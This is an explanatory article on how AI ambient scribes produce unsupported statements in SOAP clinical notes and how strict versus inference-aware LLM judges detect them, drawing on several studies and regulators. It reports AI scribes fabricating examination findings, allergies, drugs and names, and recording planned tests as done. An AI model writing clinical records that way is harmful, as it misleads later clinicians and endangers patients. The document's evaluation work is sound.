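# Detecting hallucinations in AI-written clinical notes: why general-purpose detectors struggle with SOAP notes and what specialised ones need

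## What a SOAP note is and what it means to check one against a conversation

A SOAP note records a medical consultation in four parts: Subjective, what the patient reports; Objective, what someone observes or measures; Assessment, the clinician's judgement of what is wrong; and Plan, what happens next. Many clinicians now use an ambient scribe, software that records and transcribes the consultation and then drafts the note. Some drafts contain statements that the conversation does not support, and these are hard to spot because they read as fluently as the rest of the note. To find them, a person or a program has to compare each statement in the note with the conversation.

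### From recording to signature

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes how these products turn speech into a clinical note. A microphone in the room records the conversation, and the product may also draw on the patient's existing record. Speech recognition software transcribes the recording, and some products label who said what. A large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, then summarises the transcript, often using a template such as SOAP. The product may also attach clinical codes, draft a letter or fill in fields of the health record. The clinician must review and approve the draft before anyone acts on it.

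Errors can enter at every step. Yim, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *ACI-BENCH*, a public collection of role-played consultations with notes, give the example of "hydronephrosis", a swelling of the kidney, which speech recognition rendered as "high flow nephrosis". A note with the correct word then disagrees with the transcript. It is worse when the transcript has the wrong drug and the summary repeats it, because comparing the two won't reveal the error. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025) point out in *Beyond human ears* that a scribe that only listens also misses whatever nobody says aloud, such as a patient's visible distress.

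### One invented consultation

Suppose a woman tells her doctor, "I get puffed on the stairs and my ankles are up by evening. My sister thinks it's asthma." The doctor asks, "Any chest pain?" and she answers, "No." Of her medicines she says, "Just the water tablet every morning, forty milligrams, no, sorry, twenty since March." The doctor listens to her lungs and says, "Crackles at both bases. I think your heart isn't pumping as well as it should. Double the water tablet, and we'll get an ultrasound of the heart." A scribe might draft this:

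| Part | Draft note | Whose word it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Exertional dyspnoea and ankle swelling. No chest pain. Takes furosemide 20 mg daily. | The patient |
| Objective | Bibasal crackles. | Whoever examined or measured |
| Assessment | Suspected heart failure. | The clinician who made the judgement |
| Plan | Increase furosemide to 40 mg daily. Echocardiogram. | The clinician, with the patient's agreement |

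Real notes are longer and less uniform. The Subjective part usually includes the medical and social history, and the Objective part includes laboratory and imaging results as well as the day's examination. Yim and colleagues note that no universal format exists, so two hospitals can put the same fact under different headings.

The draft repeats very few of the words in the conversation. "Puffed on the stairs" has become "exertional dyspnoea", the medical term for breathlessness on effort, and a program that looks for shared words finds none. That translation is safe, but changing "water tablet" to "furosemide" is less safe, because "water tablet" is a lay name for any diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed fluid, and nobody said which one she takes.

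When a doctor asks about chest pain and the patient says "no", the note might read "No chest pain". Neither remark supports that line on its own, so a program that compares the note with one sentence of the transcript at a time will find no support for it, even though it is accurate.

The dose causes a different problem. A draft that gave her current dose as 40 mg would match the transcript but be wrong, because she immediately corrected herself. In the Plan, 40 mg is right even though the doctor never says the number, because the new dose is double her current 20 mg.

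The transcript mentions asthma in connection with the sister, but a checker that only searches for the word would accept "asthma" in the Assessment, where it would appear as the doctor's opinion. The section also matters for the swollen ankles. The patient's word is enough to put them under Subjective, but "ankle oedema" under Objective would mean that the doctor had looked, and nothing in the conversation shows that. Topaz and colleagues list this kind of mistake among AI scribes' known failures, which include attributing patients' statements to clinicians and clinicians' statements to patients.

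### Contradictions, additions and omissions

An unsupported statement is one in the note that the source does not back. Researchers and vendors mostly call it a hallucination. The term covers two things that a checker has to find in different ways. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts real examples of both, collected by Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog.

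In one case, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient learned of a condition the test had not found. This is a contradiction because the note states the opposite of the source, so a checker can detect it by finding the right passage. In another case, the note recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, a drug the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. This is an addition, and because no passage conflicts with it, a checker has to establish that nothing in the whole conversation supports it.

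An addition can also be true. When annotators went through notes for Yim and colleagues, they marked a blood pressure reading, a sentence saying that all questions had been answered, and the stated purpose of a shoulder scan as unsupported by the dialogue. In a real clinic, the blood pressure might have come from a machine, and the doctor might have known the purpose of the scan without saying it. A statement is unsupported if it has no basis in the source, whether or not it is true of the patient.

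An omission is something established in the conversation that the note should record but doesn't. Healthwatch's cases include one, a consultant's instruction that the patient should seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication. To find omissions, a reviewer works in the opposite direction, from conversation to note, and has to judge what was worth recording, because a note isn't meant to include everything that was said.

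Checkers often begin by splitting the note into atomic facts, the smallest claims that can be checked alone. The Subjective part of the invented note contains at least five: she is breathless on effort, her ankles swell, she has no chest pain, she takes furosemide, and her daily dose is 20 mg. The checker then tests each fact for entailment. One text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second, so "she takes furosemide 20 mg daily" entails "she takes furosemide", but not the reverse. A fact is supported if the source entails it, contradicted if the source entails its negation, and an addition if the source entails neither. Under this strict definition, "your heart isn't pumping as well as it should" entails "suspected heart failure" only if the reader adds some medical knowledge.

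A program can do this work in several ways. A general-purpose detector is a method built and tuned on non-medical text, mostly news. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to compare a note with its source and report errors. Two figures describe how well either performs:

- Recall is the share of real errors that the detector flags. If 20 statements are wrong and it flags 15 of them, recall is 75%.
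- The false-alarm rate is the share of error-free notes or statements that it flags. If 200 statements are sound and it flags 10 of them, the rate is 5%.

Neither figure means much alone, since a detector that flagged everything would have perfect recall. Calculating either one also requires knowing where the errors are. Researchers either create planted errors, whose location and type they know, or have annotators search for natural errors, which a model made unprompted while writing a note.

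### Use, oversight and the spread of errors

AI scribes are widely used. In September 2025, Topaz and colleagues reported that about 30% of physician practices used them, and cited one large health system where more than 7,000 physicians had used them in over 2.5 million consultations within 14 months. Stanciuc reports that England's health service uses 27 different scribes.

Regulators mostly leave the checking to the clinician. The MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, says in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) that a scribe is a medical device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments, but not if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review. A scribe can also propose clinical codes without becoming a device, provided it works from terms spoken aloud and infers nothing the speakers left implicit. A plain summariser does become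 a device if its maker claims that it guides diagnosis. The Royal College of Physicians objected that similar technologies could be regulated differently because of how companies market them. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to health service leaders, makes users responsible for validating a scribe's output before they rely on it.

Australia makes a similar distinction. Its Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regards a scribe as a likely medical device if, among other things, it "generates clinical conclusions or assessments". The TGA reviewed the 12 most widely used scribes and found that eight had functions likely to meet the definition, according to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026). In the United States, Topaz and colleagues wrote, most scribes operated without specific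 oversight from the Food and Drug Administration as of September 2025 because they often counted as administrative tools.

An error that survives the clinician's review can spread to later documents, because other software now reads the record to write them. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested this by having LLMs read the records of 300 hospital admissions and write the hospital-course section of each discharge summary. The records came from MIMIC-III, a research archive that predates LLM-written notes.

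In one experiment, researchers planted a diagnosis in a single note that was otherwise absent from the patient's record, and worded it as an open possibility. The control was the same record with the same passage reworded and no diagnosis added. The main model included the planted diagnosis in its summary in 24.6% of cases when the condition often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%, and the two models with the best accuracy ratings included the diagnosis most often. The summaries nearly always still called it "possible". Standard scores of summary quality barely changed, so those scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

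A clinician on the team then reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that only 14 of the planted diagnoses truly lacked support in the record. Seven of those 14 had reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. (Half the pairs were chosen because the diagnosis had carried over, so seven in 14 is not a rate.)

In the other experiment, which planted no false diagnosis, Liu and colleagues inserted LLM-written summaries of earlier notes into the record and compared the results with those from records padded to the same length with copied human text. An LLM judge split each finished discharge text into at most 60 claims and labelled each one supported, contradicted or not addressed by the version a clinician had written. When LLM summaries made up a quarter of the record, the supported share fell by 3.7 percentage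 points, the contradicted share hardly changed, and the number of additions (claims the clinician's version did not address) grew. When they made up half the record, rated accuracy was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with copied snippets. The researchers call the effect modest, about half the variation between runs. It came from the content of the summaries, since copied notes that an LLM had only reworded did almost no harm.

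The inserted text was synthetic and the records came from hospital wards, so these percentages don't measure how often a scribe's mistake spreads in practice. They are still a reason to doubt that the next program to read the record will filter the mistake out.

The number of mistakes to filter depends on what counts as a mistake, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about "furosemide" in the invented note. The disagreement is about clinical inference, a statement nobody made aloud but that a trained clinician could draw from what was said. The TGA's *Digital Scribes* also lists clinical inference among the features that may make a scribe a medical device. On one view, the standard should be strict, and a note may contain only what the speakers said, in the same or equivalent words, so "furosemide" is an error. On a second, inference-aware view, reasonable clinical inference also counts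 as support, so "furosemide" passes if a clinician could soundly conclude it from a 20 mg water tablet. On a third view, an error rate has no meaning until one knows which standard the reviewers applied.

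## The view that a note may contain only what was said

One argument for the strict standard is that later readers of a clinical note usually cannot tell which lines record what happened and which were inferred. The next doctor to open the record was not in the room and usually has no recording to check. She takes "bibasal crackles" to mean that somebody listened to the chest, and "suspected heart failure" to mean that the clinician who signed the note suspected it. If a scribe inferred either line from the rest of the conversation, she has no reason to give it less weight. Software that reads the record can make the same mistake, as Liu and colleagues found when models copied a planted diagnosis into discharge summaries.

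The clinician who signs the note also has a stake, because readers will attribute every judgement in it to them. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an evaluation of a trial in outpatient clinics, one doctor complained that the tool "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a cardiology clinic's account of its own scribe, describes a draft that read "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about their cancer history. If the cardiologist had signed the draft, the record would have shown them advising on cancer treatment.

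These may not be isolated cases. Users told Australia's regulator that scribes "frequently propose diagnosis or treatment options" beyond those the clinician had stated, according to *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*, a report from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners. Under the strict standard, such suggestions don't belong in the note, so nobody has to judge the scribe's reasoning.

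### Errors that look like good notes

When a scribe writes something absurd, somebody will probably notice. At the cardiology clinic, the scribe wrote the stomach medicine pantoprazole as "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. Patients can catch strange claims too. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a woman who agreed to AI transcription and then found a drug she had never taken in a medical letter.

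"No masses found" is more dangerous. Evaluators in Ontario tested 20 scribes for public procurement, and nine of them fabricated information, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. One example was that very phrase, although nobody in the recording had mentioned masses. The words are routine in sound notes, so nothing about them prompts a second look, and a later doctor may conclude that someone examined the patient and found nothing. (The tests covered tools in use up to summer 2025, as the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, points out, and newer versions may do better.)

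In the outpatient trial, 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations. Their examples included drug allergies, smoking status, weights and blood pressures that nobody had discussed. Few sentences contain such errors. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences and found that 1.47% were hallucinated. They judged 44% of the hallucinated sentences serious enough to affect diagnosis or management. Errors this rare are easy to miss, because a clinician may read dozens of accurate sentences before reaching one.

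The strict standard has an advantage in catching fabrications that sound plausible. A language model may write "no masses found" when nobody said so, because those words often appear in notes about similar patients. A checker that accepts statements because they are typical of such patients would miss the error. Under the strict standard, the checker has to find the statement in the conversation.

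### A rule that forbids inference

Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, turned this standard into written instructions. Their program drafts a summary of a clinical document, checks each sentence and rewrites those that lack support. For the check, a language model receives the source and the summary, together with a definition: the source entails a claim only if it makes that claim "explicitly and unambiguously". Anything that requires inference, clinical reasoning or prior medical knowledge counts as not entailed. The instructions also tell the model not to:

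- infer or assume missing information;
- use clinical knowledge, reasoning or common sense;
- accept a statement because it is plausible or typical, or because of its tone;
- guess what the author of the document probably meant.

The model returns a verdict, an explanation that refers to the document, and a list of unsupported phrases. Piya and Beheshti included these bans to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to find support for what one already expects.

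In their worked example, a patient's headaches had worsened over 10 days. A scan showed a mass inside the skull and what was probably an enlarged lymph node. The doctors thought a benign tumour was possible, and the pathology result was pending. The summary described "a 10-year-old male", stated that the lymph node showed that a cancer had spread, and reported the pending result as a benign tumour. The checker flagged all three statements. Medical knowledge would not have helped much in catching the last two, because either could be true of a patient with such a scan.

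The checker also reported that the patient's gender was unspecified, although the source says "he". Either it missed the pronoun or it applied the rule so strictly that it did not infer "male" from "he". Piya and Beheshti call annotations made under the rule consistent and reproducible, but they give no figure for how often two runs or two people agree.

Clinicians disagree about what counts as unsupported. In *CARE* (2026), a study of a safety layer for medical summaries, pairs of clinicians marked hallucinated sentences in three sets of documents. Their agreement ranged from 0.44 to 0.80 on F1, a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect. In the lowest-scoring set, one clinician marked 12 of 228 sentences, the other marked six, and they agreed on four. Allowing only what was said should narrow such gaps, since two reviewers can point to the same line of a transcript, but *CARE* did not test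 this.

Twenty-three people tested the whole program by comparing its summaries with ordinary LLM drafts of three clinical notes. They rated the hallucinations in each on a five-point scale, where 1 meant none. The average score was around 4 for the ordinary drafts and around 2 for the program's summaries. Three notes is a very small sample, and most of the raters had no medical degree. The program also flags sentences by how strongly the model attended to the source while writing, so the improvement may not be due to the rule. When an LLM rated SOAP-format summaries of doctor-patient conversations, the program scored 2.08 and the underlying model 2.20, a small difference.

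### What three commercial scribes got wrong

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe in detail the errors that supporters of the strict standard want to prevent. They ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C, and collected 565 notes. Fifty-seven of the consultations were recordings of British GPs with actors as patients, and 45 were American role-plays from ACI-Bench. The team wrote the other 40, including 30 with planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C listened to replayed audio, while Scribe A received the transcript and wrote two notes for each consultation. None of the scribes had a patient record to draw on.

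To find errors, a language model first made twelve passes over every note, eleven of them looking for one known kind of mistake each and the last for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers then checked each of these against the full note and transcript, with instructions to refute it if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements. After this, 618 findings remained, about one in ten of the candidates checked. Several passes often caught the same mistake, so the team estimates that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

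The review instruction that Fox and colleagues call strict was strict about what counted as an error, but it allowed notes to go beyond what was said. It told the models to reject an alleged error if the note had only paraphrased the conversation or drawn a justified clinical inference. People who accept sound clinical inference should therefore regard most of the 618 findings as errors too. This makes the findings more convincing, but it also means that a reviewer can catch errors like these without banning inference.

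Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one verified error. Part of that rate reflects the study's design, because the scribes had no patient record from which to copy a name, sex or date. Excluding invented identities and dates, the rate was 24.8%. The rate also varied by consultation set, from 43.4% for the British recordings to 13.5% for ten scenarios whose author did not know about the planted traps. The study had no clinician-written notes for comparison, so it can't show whether scribes make more errors than doctors.

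The table gives six of the 17 groups into which the team sorted its findings.

| Kind of error | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines wrong or missing | 111 | 33 | Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, became cetirizine, an antihistamine |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | An inaudible name became "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
| History written up as an examination | 42 | 10 | A telephone call produced examination findings |
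| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A heart tracing (ECG) still to be arranged appeared as performed |
| Advice or negative answers that never occurred | 20 | 8 | A question about whether an earlier doctor had explained aspirin's risks became advice given that day |
| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 | 1 | A thumb splint the clinician had ruled out appeared as applied |

On one of the telephone calls, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still included a physical-examination section describing the rash. The description may have matched what the patient said, but a later reader would believe that a clinician had seen the rash. There were ten consultations in this group, but the team could not calculate a rate because it had no reliable label for which other consultations took place remotely.

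In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question is inaudible on the recording, but the note lists a definite aspirin allergy. If the patient was having a heart attack, that line could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin when it was needed. Clinical reasoning cannot recover the missing answer, so the note should have listed the allergy status as unclear. The scribe also filled gaps instead of marking them when it invented names and sexes.

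The thumb splint is an awkward case for the strict standard. The clinician proposed it, then immediately said "not a thumb spica", the medical name for that splint, and chose a brace instead. A checker that looked only for a matching statement would find one in the proposal. "What was said" therefore has to mean what the speakers had settled on by the end, as it did for the woman who corrected the dose of her water tablet. All 11 findings come from one consultation and amount to about two distinct errors, so they show that the mistake can happen but not how often.

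The standard also can't detect omissions, because it covers only what a note may contain. Omissions made up 143 of the 618 findings (23.1%), and they include working diagnoses that the clinician had told the patient but Scribe A left out.

### How far to trust the findings

Two clinicians checked samples of the findings mixed with candidates that the models had rejected, without being told which were which. A physician co-author upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and a clinician with no other part in the study upheld 12 of 12 in a separate sample. Together they checked 33 of the 618 findings. With samples this small, the true share of sound findings could be as low as about 76%.

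Both clinicians also judged all 13 rejected candidates they saw to be genuine errors. The models may have thrown out many real errors, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown an alleged mistake. The two clinicians turned down only one item in 46, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations. They also say they did not measure which errors a signing clinician would catch, so the claim that plausible additions slip through review is still an inference from how those errors read.

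The lead author lists an affiliation with Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI systems and stands to benefit from evidence that scribes need more checking. The study did not use or test the company's products. The team released its prompts and all 618 findings with evidence from the transcripts, but did not release the notes because of the scribe makers' terms of service.

The findings are also relevant to the claim that different checkers can apply a text-based rule in the same way. The two models and the tiebreaker upheld 32.2% of the alleged errors in doses and measured values and 24.6% of the alleged fabrications. They upheld only 6.1% of the alleged omissions and 4.5% of the claims that a note had presented a plan or possibility as done or definite. A dose either matches the transcript or doesn't, but whether a note makes a tentative plan sound too firm is a question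 of degree, and whether it should have included a fact depends on what the reviewer thinks a note is for.

That pattern supports the strict standard for numbers and named facts. The support is weaker for how firmly a note states something, where errors can do real harm. The grading model rated 44 of 46 findings likely to affect care or safety in the two groups where notes recorded planned tests as done or alternative treatments as ordered. However, the percentages depend on more than how easily a claim can be checked. The first model may have proposed weaker candidates in some categories, and a more lenient review instruction raised the share upheld in every category compared.

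### Ordinary clinical writing

The main objection to the strict standard is that it also counts normal clinical writing as hallucination. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, a paper from the documentation company Augnito, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) asked an LLM judge to flag every claim that the speakers had not explicitly stated. In a consultation about stomach pain, the patient reported nausea but no vomiting, and the judge flagged "nausea without emesis", although emesis is the medical word for vomiting. It also flagged "lisinopril", because the patient had used the brand name, Zestril, and "in no acute distress", a stock phrase for a patient who looks comfortable. Across 100 consultations, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%, compared with 9.1% when the judge could accept clinical inference. A clinician who received warnings at the higher rate would soon have reason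 to ignore them.

A defender of the strict standard can accept the first two examples, since a rule that allows equivalent words lets both pass. But a checker needs medical knowledge to recognise that "emesis" means vomiting or that Zestril is lisinopril, so AgenticSum's ban on clinical knowledge must be narrowed so that the checker may use it to translate a statement but not to add to it. Writing "furosemide" for "water tablet" would still fail because it adds to what was said.

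"In no acute distress" is harder to accept. Vachhani and colleagues defend it as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript they print contains no vital signs or remarks about how the patient looked. As with the telephone examination, though on a smaller scale, the note records an observation under Objective that nobody is known to have made.

The same sample note lists the patient as 54, with a 15 pack-year smoking history. The transcript doesn't include his age, and includes only that he smoked for about fifteen years, not how much. A pack-year is one pack a day for a year, so the figure is right only if he averaged about a pack a day. The paper lists neither detail among the hallucinations for this consultation, and both look routine.

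The strict standard has its biggest drawback in the Assessment. The doctor in that consultation stops the patient's ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach and orders a test for a bacterium that can cause ulcers, but never says what he thinks is wrong. The scribe wrote "peptic ulcer disease". Under the strict standard, it would have left the diagnosis for the doctor to fill in. That keeps a guess out of the record, but the doctor then has to do some of the writing that the scribe was supposed to take over.

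## The view that sound clinical inference is not a hallucination

Vachhani and colleagues think a scribe should be free to write down a diagnosis the doctor never named, as it did for the patient with stomach pain, if the conversation points to it. In their view, writing a note involves interpretation, because doctors turn patients' words into medical terms, draw conclusions from patterns of symptoms and use stock phrases for normal findings. A checker that requires explicit wording for every statement will therefore mark good work as wrong, a problem they call "over literal evaluation bias".

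They argue that such a checker could do harm in two ways. Developers who train a scribe to lower its hallucination rate could teach it to stop making sound inferences, so its notes would match the transcript but leave out information the next doctor needs. Inflated rates could also mislead people deciding whether a model is fit for clinical use.

The argument only works if a checker can tell a sound inference from a fabricated claim, and most of *Beyond Literal Summarization* describes an attempt to build such a checker.

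### How the inference-aware judge works

Vachhani and colleagues' method first lists the facts stated in the transcript and the claims made in the note. It then sorts the claims into five tiers, the second of which has two parts.

| Tier | Relation to the conversation | Example from the paper | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct statement | "I have a headache" becomes "headache" | Supported |
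| 2a | Paraphrase | "Pain after every meal" becomes "postprandial pain" | Supported |
| 2b | Brand or generic drug name | Glucophage becomes metformin | Supported |
| 3 | Inference | Burning stomach pain and antacid use become "likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease) | Supported |
| 4 | Speculated overreach | "No family history" becomes a family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
| 5 | Contradiction | A patient denies drinking, but the note mentions alcohol | Hallucinated |

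The most important boundary is between Tiers 3 and 4, but the examples don't show where it lies. Tier 4 is meant for statements with no basis in the conversation, yet its example is a note that records a family history of diabetes when the patient reported no family history. That contradicts the patient, so the example belongs in Tier 5. No tier covers an inference that is plausible but weakly supported.

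The team then gave the same notes to two LLM judges. The first judge's prompt told it to act as a medical fact checker and mark any claim containing information "not directly stated in the conversation". The second judge's prompt told it to accept a claim if the transcript states it, if it is a paraphrase or medical equivalent, or if it is an inference that "a trained clinician would draw from the presented symptom picture". This judge was to reject a claim only if the transcript contradicts it, or if the claim has no basis in the transcript and nobody could reasonably infer it.

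The second judge also receives relevant entries from a medical knowledge base, which a program searches for each claim. The knowledge base draws on lists of drug names and two standard vocabularies, SNOMED CT and ICD-10. SNOMED CT gives each clinical concept a code, lists its synonyms and links it to related concepts, so an entry can show that "emesis" means vomiting. Health services use ICD-10, the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, to code diagnoses.

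These sources are better suited to translation than to inference, since a code for peptic ulcer shows only that the condition exists. Vachhani and colleagues say retrieval can also confirm that symptoms fit a diagnosis or that a plan follows guidelines, but they name no guidelines among their sources. Liu and colleagues relied on ICD codes to choose which diagnoses to plant, and they acknowledge that the codes may miss the clinical nuances of a genuinely unsupported diagnosis.

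A rule that the paper labels "non negotiable" is that a brand name and its generic name always count as the same drug, so "lisinopril" isn't a hallucination if the patient said "Zestril". The rule wouldn't help with the "water tablet" in the invented consultation, because that isn't a brand name.

The judge must also compare each claim with facts from all four parts of the note. The first judge had no such rule, so it could reject a reference to a penicillin allergy in the Plan because the allergy appeared under Subjective. The new rule fixes that but could let a different mistake through. If a patient describes a rash over the telephone and the note reports it as an examination finding, the claim passes because the rash appears somewhere in the list of facts.

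For every claim, the judge follows five steps:

1. State the claim.
2. Search the facts from all four parts for a direct mention, synonym, translation or paraphrase.
3. If there is one, mark the claim as supported and stop.
4. If there isn't, ask whether the claim is a reasonable inference, a standard summary or a change to medical terminology. If it is, mark it as supported and stop.
5. Otherwise, mark it as hallucinated and give the reason.

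Some claims must fail however plausible they sound. The paper's safety conditions require the judge to reject:

- a specific medicine, dose, frequency or duration with no equivalent in the facts;
- a diagnosis that nobody stated and the symptoms don't suggest;
- a procedure or test that nobody mentioned;
- any detail that contradicts a stated fact.

These conditions are stricter than the rest of the prompt. A judge applying them would probably reject "furosemide" where the patient said "water tablet", because the patient named no specific drug. But none of the five steps requires the judge to apply them. A judge that took the steps in order could accept an unmentioned test as a reasonable inference at step 4 and stop there.

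The paper's own analysis has the same problem. It includes a complaint that the first judge flagged an order for HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, in the Plan for a patient with classic symptoms. Under the safety conditions, the judge should flag the order if the doctor never mentioned the test.

### The sample note, line by line

Vachhani and colleagues print the stomach-pain consultation in full, with the note an LLM wrote from it. One way to sort the note's statements is by what a reader would have to add to the conversation to reach them. Translating the patient's words into medical terms requires only a medical dictionary, and an inference requires general medical knowledge. If a statement requires another fact about this patient, or a decision only this doctor could make, the LLM has invented something.

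| Line in the note | What the speakers said | Kind of statement | Do the safety conditions catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pain radiates retrosternally" | The burning "goes up into my chest" | Translation | No, and they shouldn't |
| "54-year-old" | Nothing about his age | Invention | No |
| "15 pack-year history" | He smoked "for about fifteen years" | Invention of the amount | No |
| "Frequently awakening him from sleep" | It "sometimes wakes me up" | Contradiction | Yes |
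| "In no acute distress" | Nothing about vital signs or how he looked | Invention | No, but it fails another of the judge's rules |
| "Family history is significant for peptic ulcer disease" | His father had "stomach problems, ulcers I", where the line breaks off | Inference, stated too firmly | No |
| "Peptic ulcer disease" | The doctor tests for a bacterium "that can cause ulcers" | Inference, stated too firmly | No |
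| "Reassess in 4-8 weeks" | "Follow up in four weeks" | Invention of the longer interval | Probably, as a duration |
| "Consider gastroenterology referral" | Nothing | Invention | Probably not, since a referral isn't a test or procedure |
| "Upper endoscopy" | Nothing | Invention | Yes |

The smoking figure can't be inferred from medical knowledge, and it could affect the patient's care because doctors use pack-years to decide whom to screen for lung cancer. His age may well be correct, since the doctor refers to a chart that a scribe might also have seen, but Vachhani and colleagues define the task as writing a note from the transcript.

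The safety conditions cover neither detail, because they deal with medicines, diagnoses, tests and contradictions. The judge might still reject both under its general rule against claims with no basis, but the paper doesn't report the judge's verdict on either.

The judge's instructions accept "in no acute distress" only "if vitals are normal", and the transcript contains no vital signs, so the phrase fails that rule. The patient also described his pain as "pretty bad", and only someone in the room could see whether he looked comfortable. "Alert", the word before that phrase, is easier to defend because he answers every question sensibly.

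The patient's remark about his father probably ended in "I think". Reading "stomach problems, ulcers" as peptic ulcer disease is fair, but the note leaves out the patient's uncertainty. The judge may be unable to detect the omission, because it compares the note with a list of extracted facts, which could record "father had ulcers" without the hedge. The paper then uses this uncertain family history as one of four reasons for accepting peptic ulcer disease as the patient's own diagnosis, along with his painkiller use, his symptoms and the test for the bacterium.

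The diagnosis has a similar problem. A listener could soundly infer that the doctor suspected an ulcer, because he mentioned ulcers when he explained the test. The tier scheme's example of a good inference is "likely PUD", but the note states "Peptic ulcer disease" without qualification, before any result is back. The prompt tells the judge to consider what a trained clinician would conclude from the symptoms, but the Assessment should record what this clinician concluded. Another competent doctor might have thought acid reflux, which the note also lists, was more likely, and the judge would accept that diagnosis too.

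The note's Plan suggests considering a referral to a gastroenterologist and an upper endoscopy (a camera examination of the gullet and stomach) if symptoms persist. The doctor mentioned neither. Vachhani and colleagues accept the referral because American and British guidelines recommend it for patients whose symptoms don't respond to treatment. It may be good advice, but a guideline can't show that the doctor gave it. The paper's comparison includes the referral but omits the endoscopy, which appears in the same sentence of the note and which the safety conditions plainly forbid.

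A better example of useful inference is the instruction to treat the bacterium without penicillin if the test finds it. The doctor had not discussed that treatment, but the standard drugs include amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, and the patient had said penicillin gave him a rash. The allergy rules out the usual treatment whatever the doctor was thinking, and a reminder could prevent harm.

Even so, such a reminder is a suggestion from the software. GovTech Review's *TGA focusing on the therapeutic use of AI in health care* reports that Australia's medical device rules extend to treatment recommendations that the practitioner did not explicitly state. The advice on penicillin could therefore bring a scribe under those rules, as could the unstated ulcer diagnosis.

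The comparison also includes two "genuine hallucinations" that both judges flagged, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, neither of which appears in the printed note. Those flags show that the second judge can reject an obvious fabrication, but not that it catches the less obvious ones in this note, such as the pack-years or the change from "sometimes" to "frequently".

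### What the matching averages can show

The full test covered 100 anonymised transcripts from several specialties, including cardiology, dermatology and family medicine. Human annotators flagged 10.4% of claims on average, close to the second judge's 9.1% and far below the first judge's 35.2%. Vachhani and colleagues take this as confirmation that the first judge's instructions, not real errors, caused its extra flags.

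Many of them surely did, since the first judge rejected plain synonyms, but that doesn't show that inference is safe. In the comparison for the stomach-pain consultation, ten claims changed from flagged to accepted. Five were translations or drug names, which a strict standard would also accept if it allowed equivalent words. The other five were inferences, including the referral and "in no acute distress". The team changed the prompt, the reference material and the checking rules together, so nobody can tell how much of the 26-point fall across the whole test came from accepting inference.

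The averages also don't show whether the second judge and the humans flagged the same claims. Out of 1,000 claims, one might flag 91 and the other 104, with all 91 in common or none.

*CARE* gives an example of two judges reporting similar hallucination rates but often disagreeing about which sentences were hallucinated. In 465 sentences from AI-written notes of ACI-Bench consultations, GPT-5 marked 22 (4.7%) as hallucinated and a clinician marked 28 (6.0%). The difference of 1.3 percentage points is the same as that between the second judge and the human annotators in the Augnito study. But only 13 sentences were on both lists, so GPT-5 missed 15 of the 28 that the clinician marked. A second clinician marked 32 sentences, including 24 of the first clinician's 28.

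Vachhani and colleagues attribute their 1.3-point difference to normal variation between reviewers, but they don't measure that variation. They don't say how many people annotated the notes or what instructions they followed, although the acknowledgements thank one doctor for verifying the notes. They also don't name the models used to write and judge the notes, which makes the test hard to repeat. Augnito sells documentation software and benefits from a definition under which AI-written notes appear to have about a quarter as many errors, so somebody without that interest should repeat the test.

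### Labels between supported and hallucinated

Both judges had to call every claim either supported or hallucinated. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, a paper from another company that makes scribes, describes five labels instead:

- Directly supported: the content matches the transcript, with no meaningful deviation or assumption.
- Reasonable inference: nobody said it, but other interpretations are highly unlikely, and most clinicians would confidently infer it from the transcript alone.
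- Questionable inference: it is plausible, but so are other interpretations, and most clinicians would not be confident.
- Unmentioned: nothing in the transcript indicates it.
- Contradiction: the transcript conflicts with it.

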